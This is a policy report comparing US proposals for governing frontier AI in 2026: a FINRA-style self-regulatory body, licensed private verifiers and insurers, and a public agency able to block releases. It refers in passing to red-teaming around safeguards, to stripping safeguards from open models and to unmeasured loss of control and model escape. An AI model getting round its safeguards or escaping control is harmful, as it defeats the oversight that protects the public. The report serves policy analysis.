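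Testing AI systems could produce instructions for an attack, a national security problem that FINRA never faced in examining brokerages. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details. A small group with security clearances would give the test designers intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. Under Google's plan, staff could also hold clearances, but all final audit reports would be confidential, so the public would learn less.

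Access is mostly a problem while the SRO is voluntary, since a compulsory one could demand models and records by law. Until then, Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear agreements that tie a company's funding to access, including access to unreleased systems, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either. They also want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, so that people don't take the job only as a step toward working for a developer. Thomas would pay market wages, and his benchmark for a good AI engineer is about $1 million a year.

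Measurement may be the hardest of the five. An examiner can check whether a broker holds the money it claims, but no equally reliable test shows that a model will never help someone make a pathogen. Models also change after testing. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would describe early results as provisional. Google's procedural audits fit that advice fairly well. But a developer can follow every step of a good process and still release a dangerous model.

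Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body funded by American companies as legitimate. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups, and ring-fence money for assessments of privacy and other rights. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, an article in Tech Policy Press, makes the related complaint that by proposing rules, Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Thomas would nevertheless limit the SRO to catastrophic risks, which would make it easier to staff but probably harder for the public to trust.

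### Whether supervision would defeat the purpose

The Cato Institute argues that securities regulation began as self-regulation but gradually became government regulation. The 1934 Securities Exchange Act left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review, alter and add to the private bodies' rules. An AI body that could block a product worth billions of dollars would attract similar pressure for more government control, and each new layer of approval would reduce the speed that was supposed to justify having the body.

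Under the Constitution's private nondelegation doctrine, Congress also cannot give private parties coercive power over others unless public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. In 2022 an appeals court held horse racing's new self-regulatory organization unconstitutional because its supervisor, the Federal Trade Commission, could not modify its rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023, though litigation over enforcement continued.

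Thomas accepts that the supervisor must approve all new rules and probably needs the power to edit them. To stop a politicised supervisor from taking over, he would limit its edits to the SRO's listed subjects, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts settle disputes. This would protect the SRO's role but slow the process somewhat.

The Cato Institute would instead split the work among several "mini-FINRAs". One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests. A federal agency would either make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or review it before it took effect. Agencies would then supervise subjects they already know. But no existing agency has comparable experience with loss of control, and a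 general-purpose model might have to satisfy several bodies before release.

The history is also less damaging than it seems. The Cato Institute itself accepts that some of the SEC's expansion was justified, and FINRA still puts minor rule changes into effect immediately. An AI SRO would probably lose some independence over time, but it could still be faster than an agency that had to write every rule from the beginning.

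### A small and powerful membership

FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 members without much effect on the market. An AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) might have only a dozen members, and suspending one member's main model could disrupt millions of customers, so its board might hesitate to use its strongest sanction. The members may also be less independent of one another than they look, since Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

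Thomas replies that a small membership is easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom Madoff could hide. He also expects developers to support enforcement against their rivals, because each rule costs some firms more than others. That seems plausible for a rule that hurts only one company. It seems less plausible for an expensive test that all of them would like to avoid, so the independent governors and the supervisor would have to insist on it. Thomas would also give each company a licensed safety officer who signs off on its evaluations. These officers would form a committee with direct access to the SRO's board, modeled on a technical committee at NERC.

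### Foreign and open-weight models

A US body has little power over a developer in Beijing. This problem is greatest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. On the day Bloomberg reported the Treasury plan, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control.

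Thomas would regulate the businesses that supply foreign models to Americans. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the version for the US market. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote, partly because their staff could not get clearances for sensitive tests. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A business using a registered model would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards.

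He concedes that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model, but answers that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That may not hold for a biological attack, where one person with a downloaded model might be enough. Kahn notes that the scheme also would not cover a model that a foreign government builds for its own military. Google and Thomas both hope that countries will eventually recognise one another's approvals, so that each country tests its own companies' models.

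### Whether an agency could have the same advantages

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency everything he wants from a self-regulatory organization. It could let the agency hire outside the civil-service pay scale, fund it through an industry levy, exempt it from the usual rulemaking timetable and put industry experts on its technical committees. He also values a private board because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

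His main objection to the public version is that Congress has repeatedly combined these features in SROs but never in a direct regulator. It has given direct regulators some of the features separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, is funded by fees from the banks it supervises and has its own pay scale. But its salaries are far below $1 million, and it generally has to follow the ordinary rulemaking process.

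## The case for licensed private verifiers and insurers

FINRA has no competitor, so a broker that finds it slow or expensive cannot go elsewhere. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would license several private regulators for AI and let developers choose among them. They first proposed these "regulatory markets" in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments don't have the technical knowledge to write good tests for AI, and that companies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their design, government would set the goals and the private regulators would choose the methods. Recent US bills call these firms independent verification organisations (IVOs).

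### How a regulatory market would work

The process has five steps:

1. Government sets an outcome. It may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle that experts interpret.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Government obliges developers to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Developers can pick one and later switch.
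4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations.
5. Government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needs a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would judge companies that apply for a license against a principle, such as that their tests justify high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means and could replace the principle with specific measurements as knowledge improves.

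The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but should not compete on leniency, because all of them have to achieve the same outcome. The main purpose of competition is to attract investment in better testing tools. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would take the financial risks needed to invent such tools, even if they could hire the engineers. They also expect a successful regulator to obtain licences in several countries. A developer could then satisfy several governments through one regulator, even if those governments set different targets.

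Licensing private regulators depends on government being able to measure their results. A transport agency can count crashes among the cars each regulator oversees, and a bank supervisor can check a random sample of transactions for money laundering. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen may go years without being used that way, and during that time a careless regulator would have the same record as a careful one. Government would therefore have to repeat some of the tests itself. Hadfield and Clark accept that it would still need its own technical experts and a reliable budget.

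Hadfield and Clark suggest that overseeing five or ten private regulators may be easier than overseeing a thousand companies. That is an advantage for AI in hiring or banking, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators.

They also take warnings from two earlier failures in which government relied on private checks without adequately supervising them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise the safety work on the 737 MAX that it left to Boeing.

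### Four versions of the idea

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, published a voluntary version in 2025, called "private governance". A developer that opted in would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of the model. Fathom, a non-profit, turned the idea into model legislation and backed California's SB 813, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. SB 813 failed this session, but Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026. The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

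| Version | Status | Compulsory? | Who chooses the verifier | Legal benefit of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance | Proposal | No | The developer | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse |
| California SB 813 | Failed | No | The developer, from bodies the state attorney general accredits | A shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted | No | The company, from up to five IVOs that the consumer-protection department approves | An advantage in court, but not a full shield |
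| FRONTIER Act | Pending in committee | Yes, for very large developers | The developer, from federally licensed IVOs | None for the developer; the IVO is immune from most lawsuits |

A voluntary scheme has to offer developers something in return for the cost and intrusion of verification. A full liability shield is a strong incentive, but it could leave people injured by a certified model without compensation. It also removes much of the developer's financial reason to do more than the verifier requires. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, describe an Ohio bill that offers weaker protection, giving a verified developer a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would initially assume that the developer had been careful, but the injured person could present evidence that it had not.

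### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the lead sponsor's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill tracker LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Developers would need a licensed IVO if, over the previous three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual outside audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. An IVO would go further and judge whether the framework is adequate. The bill defines adequate as reducing catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard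 is so loose that two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one expected larger medical benefits.

At least every six months, the IVO would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress them. The developer would have 14 days to say how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to judge the plan. The rules would cover internal use of a model as well as public release. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A developer that refused access or failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Rejecting an IVO's recommended fix is not on the bill's list of punishable violations, but it could contribute to a suspension.

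To obtain a licence, an applicant would submit its testing methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and show that it is independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete or if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

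The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, few firms might risk verifying a frontier model. But the rating agencies had similar protection before 2008, so much would depend on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke a licence.

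Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which has promoted this model for some time, supports the bill because it does not write one testing method into law. Some in the industry objected to the auditing rules in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In return, developers would gain one national system, because the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on them. That could put Illinois's audit law in doubt.

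### A game model of verifiers' incentives

Nobody has yet run a regulatory market for frontier AI, so the most direct evidence on whether one would improve safety is theoretical. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market as a game in which AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings.

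Before the companies act, each verifier decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, investing costs one unit of profit and gives the verifier a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a verifier that does not invest has no chance. Companies can see whether their verifier has invested, but the government cannot. Some companies behave safely only if their verifier has invested. The simulation has 50 verifiers and 50 companies, and each tends to copy peers that earn more.

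Verification matters most where companies would choose to be unsafe but society would prefer them to be safe. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, the model's equations imply that society gains from safety once the chance of disaster exceeds about 33%, but companies would choose safety on their own only above about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range between these figures the "dilemma zone".

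They compare two ways for government to pay verifiers. A "bounty" pays only when the verifier catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every verifier, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the verifier missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the formulas give these profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, good verifier | Bounty, poor verifier | Vigilant, good verifier | Vigilant, poor verifier |
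|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good verifier | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good verifier deters companies from unsafe behaviour and then has nobody to catch. It loses money and stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant rule, a good verifier earns 0.20 in the same situation and a poor one earns nothing. This works only if the payment exceeds the extra cost of being good, which is one unit here. Even then, some unsafe behaviour remains. If companies become safe regardless of who is watching, a poor verifier earns more than a good one (1.20 against 0.20), so verifiers grow complacent and reckless companies can return.

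Bova and colleagues also simulated a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate. It deterred more unsafe behaviour than the market did, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. The market did better overall because verifiers stopped investing where they could not change companies' behaviour. But in this version of the game, a disaster harms only the company that caused it, whereas catastrophic risks from frontier AI mostly involve large harms to outsiders. When Bova and colleagues added such harms, excessive regulation became a minor concern, which would presumably remove much of the market's advantage.

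The model also assigns each company a verifier, whereas all four versions in the earlier table let the developer choose. It leaves out bribery, collusion and regulatory capture, although the paper discusses them, and it assumes that government can discover at least some of what verifiers miss. The published version of *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) reports that cutting the number of AI companies from 50 to about 10 weakened the benefits, while cutting the number of verifiers to about 10 made no difference. The FRONTIER Act might cover fewer than 10 developers.

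The bill's licensing rule resembles the vigilant incentive, since an IVO keeps its income unless it misses a serious failure. The rule would have the same effect only if the licence were worth more than the money an IVO could save by testing carelessly, and if government found out about the failures.

### Developers hiring their own referees

The essay in AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier known for strictness might lose customers to a less strict one. In a market of five equally large developers, a verifier that offended one would lose a fifth of its potential business. Field evidence from other industries suggests that auditors are more lenient towards firms that choose them.

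Hadfield and Clark expect verifiers to expose rivals that cheat, and they would have government revoke licences. The FRONTIER Act adds conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent. These measures may help, but a developer could still decline to renew a strict verifier's contract. Government could take the simple step of assigning verifiers to developers. Verifiers could still compete for licences but not for customers, so they would have less reason to keep prices down.

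The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Before operating, a developer would have to find an insurer willing to pay for harm its models cause. The insurer could inspect the developer before agreeing to a price. The insurer, too, would be chosen and paid by the developer, but if it was too lenient, it would lose its own money when an accident occurred.

Insurers can sometimes reduce risk more effectively than the people they insure. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who installs a fire-resistant roof also protects the neighbours. The homeowner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would have a reason to spread a safety technique from one to the others.

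This incentive stops at the limit of the policy. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $1 billion would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one. Insurers also need to know when a court would hold the developer responsible, and Hadfield and Freedman argue that they cannot price AI risk until government has settled the liability rules.

### What nuclear and cyber insurance suggest

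Nuclear power is probably the closest precedent, because accidents are rare and the worst ones are enormous. When the United States was preparing for commercial reactors in the 1950s, no insurer would take on the risk alone, so insurers formed pools that together offered $60 million of liability cover per reactor. Congress thought this was far too little. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it added $500 million of government indemnity and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

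Private insurance still covers only a small share of the cost of a major nuclear accident. US operators now buy $500 million of cover for each site, and if an accident costs more, all the country's reactor owners contribute afterwards, raising the total to roughly $16 billion. Japan required only 120 billion yen of cover at Fukushima, but compensation for the 2011 disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, and the state has provided most of the financing. Nuclear insurers do inspect plants, and mutual liability gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. But insurers have always worked alongside a public regulator that can shut a reactor down, so their record does not show that insurance could replace a regulator.

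Cyber insurance developed slowly, even though it had far more claims to learn from than AI insurance does. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the market took about 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify customers' security. As a result, insurers mostly priced the risk without reducing it. This slightly understates their contribution, since many began requiring stronger login security after ransomware losses rose around 2020. But they also withdrew from the largest risks. From 2023, the Lloyd's of London market required cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, which could hit thousands of customers at once.

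AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission from US regulators to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS attributes insurers' caution mainly to poor information, because they cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. Licensed verifiers could inspect a frontier developer more easily than thousands of businesses that use AI. An insurer that chose and paid the verifier would want an accurate answer, which would remove much of the conflict of interest in the IVO proposals.

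Even with better information, insurers would not have enough money to cover the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up cash as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. This would draw on more capital than insurers have, and the price of the bonds would show how dangerous investors thought a developer was. However, investors who hold many small stakes have less reason than an insurer to inspect developers.

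Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters directly. Developers above a computation threshold would have to join and pay fees that reflect their risk, and they alone would be liable, even if they had not been negligent. To set these fees, the government would have to judge how dangerous each developer is, which requires much the same expertise as regulating it. Trout notes that the financial argument for the scheme does not extend to existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

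## The case for a public agency that can block a release

Supporters of a public regulator want Congress to let a government agency block the release of a model that fails its safety tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft. An insurer can charge a reckless developer more, and a private verifier can report the developer, but neither can order it to keep a model off the market.

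### Why supporters want a public veto

The argument starts with harms that money cannot repair. A court can make a developer compensate a bank for lost data, but compensation would not end an epidemic. Some releases also cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and a recall order would affect only the people willing to obey it.

Blocking a model deprives people of a useful product, while releasing it puts people at risk who never chose to use it. Supporters also think the right to make such decisions belongs with officials who act under a published law, whom courts can overrule and voters can indirectly remove. OpenAI partly agrees, arguing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Khan (2026), in a commentary on that plan with the same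 title, adds that legislators need enough expertise to write their own policy. If they merely ratified a company's draft, the process would be democratic only in form.

However, the democratic argument is stronger on who should set the acceptable level of risk than on who should run the tests, since Congress could democratically decide to license private testers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates these two tasks. Under its proposal, private firms might eventually check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough, because that judgment is a matter of public policy.

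An agency isn't accountable just because it is public. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models through export controls in June 2026, Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). She wanted Congress to set lasting standards. A new agency without clear legal criteria would invite the same complaint.

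Polls show broad support for regulation. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But neither question mentioned an agency, a licence or a blocked product, and both polls came before the incidents of 2026. Pew also found that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Many people evidently want regulation but doubt the government's ability to carry it out, which complicates an argument that rests on public consent.

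### What aviation, drugs and nuclear power contribute

Proposals for an approval agency predate today's chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal body that would sort algorithms by complexity and potential harm, and keep the most dangerous off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Anderljung and colleagues applied the idea to frontier models in 2023 and discussed licences for releasing a model and possibly for developing one. Each later proposal has borrowed from the regulation of at least one older industry.

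Amodei takes aviation as his model. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on the standards that apply, and the manufacturer then proves through analysis, ground tests and flights that the design meets them. The FAA can also act after certification, as it did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. AI proposals borrow both the proof before use and the power to reverse a decision. But aircraft certification covers particular loads, speeds and altitudes, with trained pilots at the controls. A general-purpose model has no such limits. It may draft a school essay for one user and advise a virologist for another, and its developer cannot list every use in advance.

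Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to clear thalidomide because the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed it. However, the FDA approves a drug for a stated condition and dose, based on trials in patients who resemble its future users. An AI tester has to worry about the least typical user, such as a person trying to make a pathogen, and cannot ethically run a trial of a real attack. Amodei also criticizes current drug regulation. He says drugs usually take seven or eight years to go from entering the regulatory process to approval, and he wants quicker approvals for medicines that AI helps to discover.

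A US utility needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a reactor, and the commission stations inspectors at every operating plant. A similar agency for AI would oversee training and internal use as well as release. The comparison fails partly because a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied, so a thief who stole its parameters could run it on any suitable computers. AI development also moves faster. The commission took almost four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and a frontier developer may release many models in that time. Amodei reserves the nuclear comparison for future systems that threaten humanity as a whole, which he thinks might need stricter rules than the ones he proposes now.

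All three regulatory models share a weakness, because an approval describes a product only as it was when the agency examined it. Developers update their models after release and connect them to new tools, and users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI proposes thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. ARI proposes standing teams of examiners like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Banking is probably the better comparison, because bank examiners supervise organisations whose business changes all the time.

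### Three designs from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published their plans eight days apart in June 2026, and ARI followed in August. Anthropic's plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*, is a detailed companion to Amodei's essay.

| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training above 10^25 FLOP, plus a test of revenue or research spending | "The most capable" models, with no figure | Training of at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year spent on training |
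| Evaluator | The developer and at least one independent evaluator; government might take over later | CAISI, with private auditors and assessors | Government examiners; accredited private verifiers may join later |
| Power to block | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on released models | None; CAISI recommends safeguards | Emergency orders against development, internal use or release |
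| Courts | The agency might have to sue for any remedy; developers get a fast appeal | Not specified | An order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| State law | Stays unless federal law is at least as strong | Federal law replaces state rules on the same risks | States may set stricter rules |

Anthropic's plan resembles the FAA less than Amodei's essay suggests. Developers would publish test results when they release a model and a wider risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review that report. The agency could then act on any of four violations:

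- the developer did not complete or publish the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency would mostly act on models already in use, and developers would not need a certificate before each release. It could limit access to a model in extreme cases, or forbid the developer to release another until it had corrected the violation. To prevent abuse, Anthropic also suggests that the agency should not act on its own assessment of risk. If a developer and a competent evaluator both judged a model safe but government biologists disagreed, the biologists could not block it, however good their evidence.

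OpenAI would make the evaluation compulsory, unlike the White House's executive order of the same month, but would let the developer decide whether to release the model. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would test the most capable models before public release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

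Khan thinks this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one, which would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. She acknowledges that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. But the design also removes the only means of blocking a release. She would match CAISI's funding to its workload or give it a limited extension when it ran late. She also says that with roughly five frontier developers, government staff could test the models directly, which might be faster than certifying a new industry of private assessors.

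ARI proposes the opposite default. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. Developers would write the conditions for stopping into their own frameworks, and the regulator would hold those frameworks to a minimum standard that could only be raised. Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. ARI models these filings on the reports listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

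OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules on the same risks. It argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead testing because no state can fully match its expertise and resources. Khan is concerned about the order of events, because Congress could cancel state laws in a day but CAISI would need years to develop its tests. In the meantime, neither level of government would have a working regime. Anthropic's condition that the federal law must first be at least as strong as the state laws would reduce that danger, as long as Congress judged strength by what the regulator could actually do.

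### Whom Anthropic's threshold misses

Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $4 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
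| Birch | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $150 million | $700 million | No |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | $900 million | $1.5 billion | No |

The rule is meant for companies like Alder. Birch used 20 times the threshold in computation but is too small on both financial measures. If it let anyone download its model's parameters, its low revenue would not indicate how widely people used the model. Cedar has plenty of money but trained its model efficiently and stayed below 10^25. The law would not cover that model even if better algorithms had given it the same biological knowledge as Alder's.

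ARI's threshold would catch Birch if it had spent at least $100 million of its budget on training, but would still miss Cedar. Both ARI and Anthropic expect computation to become a worse guide and suggest moving to a test of capabilities. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 already uses such a test. It covers any model that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). That could include all three companies. But a developer could not be sure before training whether the law applied to it, and the phrase "could be modified" might bring in a great many harmless models.

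The financial tests are meant to spare small firms the cost of compliance, which is sensible. But they are a poor measure of danger, and they matter more each year as training at 10^25 FLOP becomes cheaper. A regulator could keep the financial tests for expensive duties such as regular audits and still require a basic biological and cyber test from companies like Birch.

### Bills in Congress

When Anthropic published its plan in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described its ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. But some members of Congress had wanted a strong regulator for years. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

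Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the job to the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would have 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not comply. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal said the programme would look for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. The company plans are narrower and concentrate on catastrophes. The department runs nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is well placed to judge some of the threats Blumenthal listed, but it has no obvious expertise in labour markets.

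House members Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, first took a milder approach. Their June 2026 draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would require the leading developers to have safety frameworks and two independent audits a year. Their later FRONTIER Act would also let the federal government suspend a model.

Warner's July bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and require developers to register frontier models. Developers would also have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Fines would start at $100,000 for each day a company kept a model available without complying. For a developer with $4 billion in yearly revenue, that is less than 1% of average daily revenue, so the minimum fine alone might not deter it. Two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act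 in the same week, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

By September, negotiators in the Senate's main talks wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws. Semafor reported that a bill by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the Republican Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which would leave out cyberattacks and loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

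None of this produced a law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

On the same day, Warner tried to pass a separate bill that would have made government review compulsory. He sought unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects, and one Republican objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because there was no recorded vote, we don't know how many senators would have voted for the bill. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary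 accord that day, which gave opponents an alternative to point to.

### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing doubt that an agency would know enough to use a veto well. Amodei takes this concern seriously, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, but he now thinks the dangers are clear enough to test for. Khan is less sure, pointing out that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how close AI is to improving itself without human help. An agency could probably defend blocking a model that had helped testers plan a cyberattack, but it would have a harder time defending a decision based on a disputed measure of a model's tendency to escape control.

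Delay has a downside even when the agency is right to be careful. A model waiting for approval cannot help a hospital or find flaws in a bank's software. A firm deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but its effect depends heavily on what happens when it passes. Under OpenAI's rule, the public bears the risk of an unfinished test, while under ARI's rule for disputed safeguards, the developer bears the losses from waiting. Khan's limited extension would be a compromise, although an understaffed agency might come to use every extension it was allowed.

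A fixed cost could hurt small firms most because, as Axios notes, they lack the large developers' lawyers, security teams and government contacts. The thresholds exempt most start-ups, but Khan compares the audits and tests to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. A firm whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million could suddenly need an outside evaluator, regular risk reports and a much larger security programme. A gradual scale of duties would make this jump smaller, but none of the three plans contains a detailed one.

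Open models are harder to regulate. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it, add a filter or report misuse. It cannot reliably do any of these after publishing the parameters, and Khan observes that incident-reporting rules barely work if the developer cannot see how people use the model. A regulator can therefore intervene most effectively before release, but that is also when a mistaken refusal would do the most damage to researchers and small companies that depend on open models.

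A US licensing requirement for open models might also violate the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. No court has settled whether a model's parameters count as speech.

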